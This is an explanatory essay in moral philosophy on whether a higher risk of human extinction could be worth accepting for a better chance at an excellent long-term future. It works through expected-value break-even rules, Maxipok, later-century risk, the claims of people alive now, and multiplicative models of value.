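# Accepting a higher risk of extinction for a better chance at an excellent future

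## The choice between a safe mediocre future and a risky excellent one

Philosophers who study humanity's long-term future ask how likely humanity is to survive and how good its future will be if it does. A civilisation could last for billions of years and still waste most of its opportunities, and some choices might make an excellent future more likely only by also making extinction more likely. Whether such a trade could be worth making depends both on how much it raises the risk of extinction and on how much better an excellent future would be than an ordinary good one.

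*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a future that is good by ordinary standards, called common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live in our solar system at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm someone else. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering anyone, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Suppose humanity could choose between this future for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of a future close to the best achievable and a 40% chance of extinction.

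Moorhouse and MacAskill lean towards choosing the lottery over the utopia, though they don't find this view intuitively obvious. They also feel the pull of keeping the utopia, which is the natural answer. If they are right about value, one should prefer the lottery to many futures that seem wonderful and, in absolute terms, would be.

### What the numbers mean

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare futures on a scale with two fixed points. Extinction, in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place, has a value of 0. A best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go, has a value of 1. A near-best future, which they also call a "eutopia", has at least 90% of that value. In a mediocre future, humanity survives but achieves only a small fraction of the best feasible value, however pleasant life may be. A future with enough suffering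 would have a value below 0.

An existential catastrophe is any event that locks in a future of almost no value. Extinction is the clearest case, but Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, 2026) gives others. A totalitarian regime might take over the world and never fall. A superintelligent AI might push humanity aside and keep a few people alive, much as people now keep giant pandas. The paper adds that the end of the human species need not be an existential catastrophe, since something valuable might take its place. The definition of extinction above excludes that case.

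The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 60% chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. If the good outcome is only just near-best, with a value of 0.9, the expected value is 0.54. So the gamble is better than common-sense utopia if that utopia is worth less than 0.54, and worse if it is worth more than 0.6.

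Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define values such as 0.54 for whole futures. A near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if and only if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and extinction is better than a guarantee of the other future. The same test works at any odds. If a 10% chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is exactly as good as some guaranteed future, that guaranteed future has a value of 0.1.

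The method comes from the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, and it works only for views of value that meet the theory's conditions. A view must be able to rank any two gambles. If it ranks A above B and B above C, it must also rank A above C. For any three outcomes, there must be some odds at which a gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. And if A is better than B, then a given chance of A must be better than the same chance of B when everything else stays the same. Some moral views don't meet these conditions, for instance because they treat certain futures as impossible to compare. The method can't assign numbers to futures on those views, so it can't settle the choice between the safe future and the risky one.

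On this definition, the value a view assigns to a future depends only on which gambles the view favours, so caution about risk affects it too. Suppose two people agree on all the facts about happiness and population, including that a near-best future would contain a million times as many happy lives as common-sense utopia. If one would take the 60–40 lottery and the other wouldn't, they assign different values to common-sense utopia.

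Saying that common-sense utopia is worth 0.001 therefore only restates the preference for the lottery. Defending the lottery requires an independent reason for ranking the gambles that way, such as an argument that the value of good lives keeps adding up however many there are.

Intuition gives limited guidance here. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports the common-sense judgement that no future is good enough to justify giving up a certain common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of reaching it and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. Most readers will probably agree, but this judgement shows only that common-sense utopia is worth at least 0.001. Someone who values common-sense utopia at 0.3 can consistently refuse this gamble and accept the 60–40 lottery. Rejecting the lottery as well requires the much stronger claim that common-sense utopia delivers more than half of the value that is feasible.

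Views differ enormously on how valuable common-sense utopia is compared with the best feasible future. In an illustration where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 on a view where value has no ceiling, and 0.8 on two views where it does. At 0.8, common-sense utopia is hardly mediocre, and a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction is better than a guarantee of it only if the chance of success exceeds 80%. At 0.0001, any chance above one in ten thousand is enough.

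Forethought's *Against Maxipok* describes an existential catastrophe as one that leaves the future roughly as bad as extinction would. If common-sense utopia is worth only 0.0001 and can never change, it seems to qualify, even though everyone in it is happy. The choice between safe mediocrity and risky excellence more naturally describes cases with intermediate values, where the safe option has real worth but the lottery might still be better.

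### Three ways of accepting more risk

People often confuse three ways of accepting a higher risk of extinction. One is to spend less effort on preventing it, another is to tolerate a higher risk as a side effect of pursuing something else, and the third is to raise the risk deliberately because one wants extinction to be more likely. An argument for one of these may not support the others.

MacAskill defends moving some effort from survival to improving the quality of the future. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), which opens his August 2025 series, argues that work on quality is "in the same ballpark of priority" as work on survival. The argument rests on a model in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which multiplies the probability of survival by the expected value of the future given survival. Work on quality includes making it less likely that a small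 group seizes power, giving advanced AI good and reflective values, and deciding well about space and the rights of digital beings. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) surveys such actions in more detail. MacAskill isn't confident that this work should come ahead of work on survival, mainly because progress on it may be harder.

Part of his case is that the quality of the distant future is neglected. Most people already care about not dying in a catastrophe, and far fewer care whether the distant future is excellent or merely fine, so an extra person may achieve more by working on quality. This is a sensible reason to change jobs, but it gives no reason to take the 60–40 lottery, because the merits of that choice don't depend on how many other people are working on the problem. If nobody replaces the person who changes jobs, the risk of extinction may also end up higher than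 it could have been, but that person has not chosen a more dangerous course for everyone else.

*Beyond Existential Risk* goes further and defends accepting risk as a side effect, at least in one imagined case. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone on Earth, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Forming one would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. It would also bring a permanent loss of cultural and moral diversity and more authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. Let V be the value of the future if humanity survives without the world government. Setting aside all other risks, refusing has an expected value of 0.99 × V and accepting has an expected value of 0.95 × V. Refusing is better by 4% of V, and it would stay better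 as long as the permanent loss exceeded 1%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it includes only the value of the long-run future. It leaves out what a 1% chance of being murdered means to the people alive at the time, and MacAskill himself says that special obligations to present people generally favour work on survival. The governments in this story also only decline to remove a danger that terrorists pose, whereas anyone who gives up the guaranteed utopia for the 60–40 lottery brings a 40% risk of extinction into a world that had none. Many people would judge that far more harshly, even if the expected values were the same.

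A survival gamble is a choice that lowers the chance of survival in order to raise the quality of the future. The person who makes one would be glad to get the excellent future without the risk, unlike someone who raises the risk because they want extinction to be more likely.

On some views of value, there is a low limit to how good the future can be but no limit to how bad it can be. A tiny chance of a vast and hellish future can then outweigh every good outcome, and promoting extinction might look like one of the best things a person could do. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a strange conclusion and count it against such views. Neither they nor Forethought proposes promoting extinction.

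Saying that a gamble is better is also different from saying that anyone may take it. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that one should "hope for" the 60–40 lottery, but they note that a moral view can put values on outcomes without always telling people to bring about the best one. MacAskill says more explicitly that he does not claim people should always maximise the good "no matter what means are involved". His nearer goal is "viatopia", a state from which society could steer itself towards a near-best future, and he expects the risk of existential catastrophe in it to be very low. He therefore does not give anyone permission to endanger humanity in his series, though his arguments about value might still support a survival gamble in some cases, whether or not he would welcome that.

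### Where the debate came from

The debate began with Maxipok, a rule of thumb from Bostrom (2002) that favours the safer future. In *Existential Risks*, he proposed that people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, replied that the huge stakes of the long-term future don't justify focusing on existential risk alone, since many other actions may also affect how well that future goes. Forethought has since argued that Maxipok makes sense only if nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or extremely good, and that this is probably false.

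### What the answer depends on

If Bostrom's picture of the future were right, survival gambles would hardly ever arise, because a safe future would almost always be an excellent one. If many futures fall between extinction and excellence, whether to take such a gamble depends first on how fussy value is, meaning how narrow a range of futures comes close to the best. That determines whether common-sense utopia has a value closer to 0.8 or to 0.0001, and no other disagreement changes the result of the 60–40 lottery as much.

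The lottery is also simpler than any real choice, because its worst outcome is extinction. Real attempts to reach an excellent future might lead to something worse than extinction. On one of the views in Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration, the worst feasible future has a value of −10,000. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of that future subtracts 1 from a gamble's expected value, which is as much as the best feasible future would add if it were certain. This can count against pursuing an excellent future, if doing so creates new ways to produce suffering on a huge scale. It can also make extinction look less bad, since some of the futures it prevents would have been terrible.

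A mediocre future could still improve, whereas extinction is permanent. Suppose that common-sense utopia is worth only 0.2 if it stays as it is, but has a 50% chance of later becoming a best feasible future. Its expected value is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, the same as the most favourable version of the lottery, and any higher chance of improvement would make it the better choice. But a mediocre future might also be permanent. Forethought thinks it reasonably likely that this century will bring a lock-in, a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and a happy society that nobody wants to change could be one of the hardest to leave.

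## How much extinction risk a better future could justify

Nobody will ever face the 60–40 lottery, because no good future can be guaranteed. Humanity's survival and the quality of its future if it survives are both already uncertain. Judging a real survival gamble requires estimating both as they stand now and how much the gamble would change them.

Forethought's *Supplement: The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a simple model in which the expected value of the future is roughly S × F. S is survival, the probability that no existential catastrophe happens this century, and F is quality, the expected value of the future if none happens.

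### Where the formula comes from

An existential catastrophe either happens this century or it doesn't, so the expected value of the long-run future is

S × (expected value without a catastrophe) + (1 − S) × (expected value after one).

A catastrophe, by definition, leaves a future of almost no value, so the second half drops out. But humanity could still meet a catastrophe in some later century. Let Q be the probability that it avoids one for a very long time, say the next billion years, given that it gets through this century. If nearly all the value at stake lies in the distant future, a civilisation that ends in the year 2300 also counts as about 0 on this scale. What remains is

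expected value of the future ≈ S × Q × F.

Strictly speaking, F is therefore the expected value of the future if humanity survives both this century and the later ones. If Q is the same for every option, it multiplies them all equally and doesn't change their ranking, so comparing S × F is enough.

The derivation assumes that outcomes after a catastrophe are worth about 0, that F is positive, and that later risk is the same whatever anyone chooses. Rounding to 0 introduces little error. Forethought counts a future as near zero if its value is within 0.001 of zero, so even with a 60% chance of catastrophe, the error in the total is at most 0.0006. Futures full of suffering fall far below that range. They count as survival and lower F. If they made F negative, raising S would make things worse, a possibility that people with suffering-focused views take seriously.

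### The break-even rule

Suppose a gamble changes survival from S to S′ and quality from F to F′. It has the higher expected value if S′ × F′ is greater than S × F. Dividing both sides by F′ gives the lowest level of survival at which the gamble still pays:

S′ > S × F / F′.

MacAskill illustrates the model with S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, and says numbers like these are close to his own views. The future then has an expected value of 0.08. From that starting point, the rule gives the following limits.

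| Quality after the gamble (F′) | Survival at which the gamble breaks even (S′) | Risk of existential catastrophe at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.101 | 0.792 | 20.8% |
| 0.11 | 0.727 | 27.3% |
| 0.125 | 0.64 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 84% |

Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would offset a fall in the probability of survival from 0.8 to 0.64, because 0.64 × 0.125 = 0.08, the same as 0.8 × 0.1. MacAskill notes that if the probability of survival stayed at 0.8, this small rise in F would do as much good as eliminating the 20% risk of catastrophe. Doubling F to 0.2 would offset a halving of the probability of survival to 0.4. The risk of catastrophe would then be 60%, three times as high, and a future in which we survived would on average still miss four-fifths of the best feasible value.

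If a gamble would raise the quality of the future from F to F′, it could justify a fall in the probability of survival of up to 1 − F/F′ of its present level. This limit depends only on the proportional improvement, so one doesn't need to know how good the future will be. A low F leaves room for a large proportional improvement. Raising quality from 0.1 to the maximum of 1 would be a tenfold increase and would offset a 90% fall in survival, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 would be an increase of only a quarter and would offset a fall of at most a fifth.

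F′ is also an expected value, so it has to include the chance that the plan fails. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of doubling F and otherwise changes nothing. Then F′ is 0.15, and the probability of survival must stay above about 0.53 for the plan to be worthwhile. If failure would halve F instead, F′ is only 0.125, and the minimum rises to 0.64. Calculating the acceptable risk as if the plan were certain to work would therefore allow too much risk.

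### Room for improvement

Forethought's most striking figures can make large risks look easy to justify. With S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, removing all risk of catastrophe would raise the expected value of the future from 0.08 to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Raising F all the way to 1 would bring it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. The general formula for this ratio is

S × (1 − F) / (F × (1 − S)).

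At S = 0.95 and F = 0.05 the ratio is 361, and at S = 0.99 and F = 0.01 it is 9,801. At the other end of the range that Forethought finds reasonable, where S = 0.65 and F = 0.5, it is only 1.9. Allowing for uncertainty, Forethought settles on something like 100. The ratio is above 1 whenever S is greater than F, so a lower estimate of survival reduces the ratio, but it can still be above 1. For example, if survival is 0.3 and quality is 0.1, the ratio is almost 4.

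These ratios compare the value gained by completely solving each problem, or by taking equal proportional steps towards solving each, but nobody knows how to raise F to 1. Forethought guesses that work on quality is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two differences roughly cancel out. Work on survival is more tractable partly because a foundation can stockpile protective equipment or build bunkers without anyone else's agreement, while rules for sharing out space or protecting digital minds usually need legislation, and often a treaty.

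Whether a survival gamble is worth taking depends on how far it would raise F, not on the figure of 36. If it would raise F from 0.1 to 0.101, the probability of survival can fall only from 0.8 to 0.792 before the gamble stops being worthwhile, even though the future would still lack about 90% of the best feasible value.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought splits the effect of an action into two parts. The comparison is with a baseline in which one simply wastes the time or money. If S and F describe the baseline and S′ and F′ describe the world after the action, the change in expected value is

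(S′ − S) × F + S′ × (F′ − F).

The first term is the action's existential impact, the part that comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, the part that comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. A survival gamble has a negative existential impact and, if it works as intended, a positive trajectory impact. If a gamble lowers the probability of survival from 0.8 to 0.6 and raises the quality of the future from 0.1 to 0.2, its existential impact is −0.02 and its trajectory impact is +0.06, a net gain of 0.04 by this measure.

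The 4% loss from forming a strong world government to end bioterrorism splits in the same way. The existential impact is +0.01 × V and the trajectory impact is −0.05 × V, where V is again the value of a surviving future without that government. Under Bostrom's Maxipok rule, forming the government is the right choice, because the rule is based only on existential impact.

Refusing the government is a mild survival gamble, and by the break-even rule it stays the better choice until the risk from bioterrorism reaches 5%. This verdict is uncertain, because it reverses if the permanent loss is below 1%, and no one can estimate the permanent effect of a constitution to within a few percentage points. It also reverses if the 5% loss doesn't last and affects less than a fifth of the future's value, because the total loss would then be smaller than the expected loss from the 1% risk.

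### If every future is either nearly worthless or nearly perfect

Maxipok would be a sound rule if trajectory impact were always tiny, as it would be if what Forethought calls Dichotomy were true. Dichotomy is the claim that possible futures form two tight clusters, one of low or near-zero value and one of very high value, and that nothing anyone does can move the future outside them. Suppose that every surviving civilisation ends up with a value between 0.9 and 1, and that F is 0.95. A gamble that raised F to 0.97 could then offset a fall in the probability of survival from 0.8 to about 0.78, but no further.

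Bostrom believes something like this because he thinks a civilisation that is good enough will tend, over time, towards the best path, much as a planet's gravity pulls in an object that comes close enough, while one that doesn't escapes. Forethought offers the counterexample of an immortal dictator who rules the whole world. He might work out what is good and not care, or even refuse to find out in case the knowledge changed his mind. Since no rival could remove him, the value of his world could fall almost anywhere on the scale.

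People can also defend Dichotomy in other ways, for example by arguing that value has a low upper limit which most surviving civilisations would nearly reach, or that the best use of resources is so much better than the rest that every other future is worth almost nothing by comparison. Forethought makes two replies that apply more widely.

One reply is that different groups may divide up the future's resources. Imagine that space settlement leaves 30% of the reachable universe with people who use it as well as possible, while everyone else produces almost nothing of value. If value adds up across regions, the future is worth about 0.3 of the best possible, which is in neither cluster. Raising that group's share to 31% would improve the future by a thirtieth without preventing any catastrophe. The reply is weaker if value has a low ceiling, because 30% of the universe might be enough to reach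 it, but becomes stronger again if the other groups create suffering on a large scale.

The other reply appeals to uncertainty. Someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to a smooth spread of futures should expect a partly smooth distribution. Forethought notes an exception. If the best futures would be vastly better in the case where Dichotomy is true, that case could dominate the average. But this reasoning has no stopping point. A view on which the best use of resources is a thousand times better than ordinary uses would outweigh more modest views, a view on which it is a hundred thousand times better would outweigh that one, and so on.

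Uncertainty of this kind shows that survival gambles can arise, but it also makes them harder to justify than the figures above suggest, because even a moderate chance that the future will go well anyway rules out most of the extinction risk that would otherwise be acceptable. Suppose one is 50% confident that any surviving civilisation will converge on a future worth 0.9, whatever people do now. Otherwise F is 0.1, and a gamble would double it. The gamble then raises average F from 0.5 to 0.55, which justifies letting the probability of survival fall from 0.8 to only about 0.73. With no credence in convergence, the same gamble would justify letting it fall to 0.4.

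### When the risky worlds are also the bad ones

A change in S can also change F, because it changes which worlds survive. Forethought illustrates this with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In a well-run world, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In a badly run world, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. Across the two cases, F averages 10% and the risk averages 20%.

Now suppose someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Half of all worlds are badly run and 38% of those head for catastrophe, which makes 19% of the total. The well-run half contributes only 1%. So the chance that the rescued world is a badly run one is 19 in 20, and its expected quality is

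0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%.

The rescue is worth about a fifth of what the 10% average implied. The gap is actually a little wider, because well-run worlds survive more often, so the average quality of surviving worlds is about 12%. The idea comes from *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell 2018), which gives the example of preventing a nuclear war. Success in preventing one is evidence that such a war was a serious possibility, and perhaps that the world is disposed to violence that will spoil its future in other ways.

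A higher risk of extinction might also go with a more valuable future for those who survive. If a given amount of computing power can support far more capable AI than anyone now expects, AI could advance too quickly for people to control, but the same hardware could also create far more value for survivors. Forethought thinks the opposite correlation, in which higher risk goes with a less valuable future, is stronger, but acknowledges that this is debatable.

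If it is, preventing catastrophes is worth less than it seems, which favours accepting more risk for the sake of quality. For a gamble, though, this holds only if the added risk falls on worlds that were going badly anyway. Suppose a gamble adds 20 percentage points of risk in badly run worlds and none in well-run ones. Average survival falls by 10 points, and the loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.001. If the same 20 points fall on well-run worlds instead, average survival falls by the same amount, but the loss is 0.019, which is 19 times as great. Preventing a catastrophe tends to save badly run worlds because they were already in more danger, but a deliberate gamble adds new danger, and a society on course for an excellent future would have the most to lose by taking one.

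### What happens after extinction

Counting extinction as 0 may make some gambles look worse than they are. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if only humans died out, since the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. It also thinks there is a roughly even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. On that view, a pandemic that killed every human but spared other animals would leave part of the future's value intact, much more than would remain after an accident that destroyed all complex life.

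The possibility of aliens also lowers F, because they might otherwise have used some of the resources that humanity might use. Suppose aliens would have used half of those resources, about as well as humanity does on average, and that the two civilisations would evenly split any resources both wanted. An F of 0.1 then falls to about 0.077. Both adjustments favour taking more risk, but they depend on guesses about evolution and alien life that nobody can check, so they give little support to a decision that could kill everyone now living.

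### Gambles that change later risk

The model assumes that no option affects Q, the chance of surviving later centuries, and so leaves it out. MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, a repost of the same text with its notes, admits that this assumption isn't strictly true. He thinks dropping it would strengthen the case for quality, partly because making later centuries safer looks more like work on quality than work on this century's risks. That may be right for someone choosing a career, but a particular gamble could raise or lower later risk.

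A formula from Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows how much this can matter. Thorstad starts from a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the value of all the centuries that humanity might reach gives

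v × (1 − r) / r.

If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Call the number of centuries L. A gamble that affects later risk has to satisfy a longer version of the break-even rule:

S′ × L′ × F′ > S × L × F.

A gamble might double the quality of every later century but raise the extinction risk in each from 0.1% to 0.2%. L would fall from 999 to 499, which cancels the gain, so the gamble isn't worth taking even if it adds no risk this century. A gamble that cut later risk from 0.2% to 0.1% would be worth as much as doubling F, and could offset a fall in the chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.4. Later risk matters even more if civilisation improves over time. Thorstad works out a version in which the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Halving a small r then makes the future about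 four times as valuable.

In the world government case, a government strong enough to end bioterrorism this century would probably also suppress it in the next. If the danger would otherwise persist at 1% per century, the chance of escaping it for six centuries is 0.99⁶, or about 94%. That is less than the 95% of value that the government preserves, so forming the government is the better choice if the threat would last six centuries or more. The case counts against Maxipok only if the danger would pass sooner than that without a government.

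Thorstad concludes that a high estimate of extinction risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it, because a civilisation in constant danger has a short future to protect. Anyone who thinks both that risk is high now and that the future is immense has to believe in a "time of perils", a few dangerous centuries followed by lasting safety. Thorstad thinks this hypothesis is probably false. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would have about a 1% chance of lasting another twenty centuries. The proportions in the break-even rule would still hold, since a short future shrinks the gains and losses alike. But the distant future would no longer be so large that one could safely ignore everything before 2100.

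### The people alive now

Forethought's derivation starts with the sum of near-term and long-run value, then drops the near term on the grounds that the long run is vastly larger. S × F therefore doesn't count the deaths of everyone alive. One could include them by letting D be the near-term loss from extinction, measured on the same scale as S × F. If all the added risk is a risk of extinction, a gamble is then worth taking only if its long-run gain exceeds D multiplied by the added risk. The earlier example, which lowered survival from 0.8 to 0.6 and doubled F, gained 0.04 for 20 percentage points of extra risk. It would still be worth taking unless D were above 0.2, a fifth of the value of the best feasible future. For anyone who adds up wellbeing over billions of years, eight billion deaths would be a far smaller loss than that.

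Ordinary public policy gives them much more weight. Forethought points out that the US government values preventing one death at around $10 million. This implies that Americans alone would pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. The gamble in the example would add 200 times that much risk.

Experiments suggest that most people also think first of the immediate deaths. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants in every sample ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked only these participants which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% dead or from 80% to 100%. Choosing the second step meant judging extinction uniquely bad,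 as someone would who thought most of the loss lay in the future. Some participants also read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. Others read that survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression, and would be much happier than people today.

| Sample (total size) | Found extinction uniquely bad: no extra information | With the reminder | With the very good future |
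|---|---|---|---|
| British public (1,251) | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| US public (855) | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students (196) | 37% | not tested | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) | 86% | not tested | 95% |

Two other variations support the researchers' view that sympathy for the victims explains the answers in the first column. Among British participants, 44% found extinction uniquely bad when the species was zebras instead of humans, and 47% did when the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The zebra result held up in the US sample, where the figure was 35%. The US figure for sterility was 29%, which was not clearly different from the 19% among participants who answered without extra information.

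The last column seems to fit the S × F model well, since people judged extinction to be worse when they believed the future would be better. But some of the effect may have another cause, because the two texts differed in more than the quality of the future. The reminder described recovery and a long future only as possibilities, while the description of the very good future presented both as certain for the survivors. Participants also didn't have to choose between a safer future and a better one. If anything, the results favour keeping a good future that is already within reach. Participants thought that losing the society described was worse than the deaths of four-fifths of humanity, even though that society resembles common-sense utopia, which on some views has only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value.

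The US and Oxford samples were replications within the same paper. The later *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) did not repeat the comparison with a very good future, but it confirmed that most people consider extinction bad. In two US samples 69% and 66% said so, and in a Chinese sample 70% did, compared with 78% of Americans in the earlier work. Most of the others called it neither good nor bad. The reasons participants rated most highly included the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. The model has a place for lost progress but leaves out the pain, and it doesn't capture a duty to protect people because a duty is not a quantity of value.

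Coleman and colleagues also gave some participants a short course in expected-value reasoning. The course did not change how they ranked extinction against problems such as healthcare and education. Participants may have failed to apply the lesson, or they may not think expected-value calculations are enough to decide the ranking.

There is good reason to think it doesn't. Someone with a duty not to kill you can't fulfill it by creating enough happiness elsewhere. Making D larger doesn't capture this, because a large enough gain in F would still outweigh it. Consent raises the same problem. A person may risk their own life for a better future, but a survival gamble puts everyone at risk, and most of them will never have agreed to it.

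Unanimous consent can't be a strict requirement. Governments build roads and power stations that will kill some people who objected to them, and refusing a gamble would also affect billions of people without their agreement. But the risks people usually accept from one another are small, and those who bear them tend to share in the benefits. An extra 20% chance of extinction is not small, and in most survival gambles the benefits go mainly to people who will live long after everyone now at risk has died.

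Some gambles with extinction could benefit the very people they endanger, if the figures in Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, are right. The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the sake of superintelligent AI. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In a discussion of the paper, he adds that he wouldn't argue that considering only existing people is the correct perspective. Surgeons also need a patient's consent, and some patients refuse even when the odds are good. The comparison works only for gambles whose benefits arrive within a lifetime. If a gamble took centuries to improve humanity's values or institutions, people alive today would bear the risk without benefiting.

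## Why fussy and multiplicative views favour the gamble

A survival gamble can justify a large risk only if the future would otherwise fall far short of what it could be. MacAskill's illustrative figure of 0.1 for quality means that a civilisation that avoids catastrophe will still, on average, achieve only a tenth of the best feasible value. This is surprising, since such a civilisation may well be rich and peaceful. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a single serious moral mistake could ruin a future in which everything else goes well, and that nearly every plausible way of valuing futures turns out to be fussy when examined in detail.

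### How one mistake could ruin a good future

Moorhouse and MacAskill worry most about mistakes that a happy society might never notice. Mistakes about digital minds are an example. If such minds can exist, they may come to vastly outnumber humans. People might own them as they now own software, and the minds might then live much worse lives than they could have, even if none of them suffered. The loss is greater still if owning such a mind is wrong in itself, or if switching one off counts as a death. Giving digital minds full voting rights could also be a mistake, because they could multiply until they held nearly all the votes. That would be a disaster if something about human values is distinctively important.

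Theories of wellbeing raise a similar problem. Hedonists think only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, while objective list theorists think knowledge, friendship and beauty also make a life go well. Today this disagreement rarely affects what anyone should do, since food, health and education help people on both theories. But a civilisation that could design new kinds of mind would have to choose between them. It might fill space with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. Objective list theorists would think this future had lost almost everything of value. If the hedonists are right, a civilisation devoted to art, friendship and achievement would be very wasteful, because the same resources could have produced far more bliss.

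In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum summary of the argument, MacAskill and finm (2025; finm is Moorhouse's username) give a dozen more issues of this kind and point out that most have no safe option. For instance, whatever a society decides about population size, some reasonable view will count the result as a failure. Material abundance doesn't solve this, because people can be rich and get what they want while making the wrong choice.

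On a multiplicative view, the value of a future is the product of several factors, each scored between 0 and 1, so one low score can remove most of the value. Forethought's *Better Futures* illustrates this with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. Without the 0.03, the product would be about 0.71. Several milder failures can also do great damage, since five that each lose 30% of the value leave 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

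The examples don't quite establish the multiplicative model, though. A hedonist doesn't multiply pleasure by friendship. The happiness machines are close to perfect on hedonism and close to worthless on an objective list theory, so the example illustrates the danger of acting on the wrong theory. That danger lowers the expected quality of the future for anyone who is unsure which theory is right. But value is a product only if, on a single correct theory, good things lose their worth when another good thing is missing. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example where this seems true, a world of happy and free clones in which the lack of variety spoils the happiness and freedom.

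They also compare the future to a human life. Someone with money, friends and interesting work who suffers from chronic pain or severe depression might have a level of wellbeing closer to that of an ordinary life than to that of the best lives. This is plausible, but an ordinary life isn't close to worthless. If severe pain cut the value of such a life to 3% of its value without the pain, the person should accept a 90% risk of immediate death for a cure. Some people in terrible pain might accept, but it is hard to believe that most people with one serious problem in an otherwise good life would. The comparison supports the weaker claim that one bad factor can do more damage than it would if the factors were simply averaged.

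### The toy model as a gamble

Moorhouse and MacAskill make the idea precise with a toy model. The value of the future is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the product averages 0.5^N. With five factors, that average is 1/32, or about 0.03. A five-factor future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible future in this model, has a value of 0.48.

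Dividing 0.034 by 0.48 gives about 0.07. So if the numbers measure value in the sense needed to compare gambles, a guaranteed future better than three-quarters of the alternatives is worth as much as a 7% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. Anyone who accepts the model should give up that guarantee for a 60% chance of the best future, which is worth more than eight times as much.

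The figure depends on which future marks the top of the scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill's official definition puts the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile, where the product is about 0.64. The top-quartile future is then worth only about a 5% chance of that best feasible future. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* asked whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures. In the toy model it does, since value can still rise from 0.64 to 1.

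The case for the gamble depends even more on multiplying the factors. Averaging the same five factors instead gives a top-quartile future a value of about 0.59 and a 99.9th-percentile future a value of about 0.87, so the first is worth roughly a 68% chance of the second. Anyone guaranteed a top-quartile future should then refuse the 60–40 lottery. The two calculations differ only in whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

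The result also depends on the range assumed for each factor. Letting each factor fall anywhere between 0 and 1 amounts to assuming that society is as likely to get an issue badly wrong as to get it right. If each factor fell between 0.8 and 1 instead, the average product would be 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and most of the case for gambling would disappear. The model shows how several moderate chances of failure combine, but those chances have to be estimated separately.

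### What fixing one factor buys

The chance of survival can be treated as one more factor in the product, so by the break-even rule, doubling any other factor offsets halving it. The table below assumes that the chance of survival starts at 0.8 and that a gamble completely solves some of the five factors, raising each from an average of 0.5 to a guaranteed 1. It shows quality relative to the model's theoretical maximum.

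| Factors solved completely | Average quality | Survival at which the gamble breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.025 |

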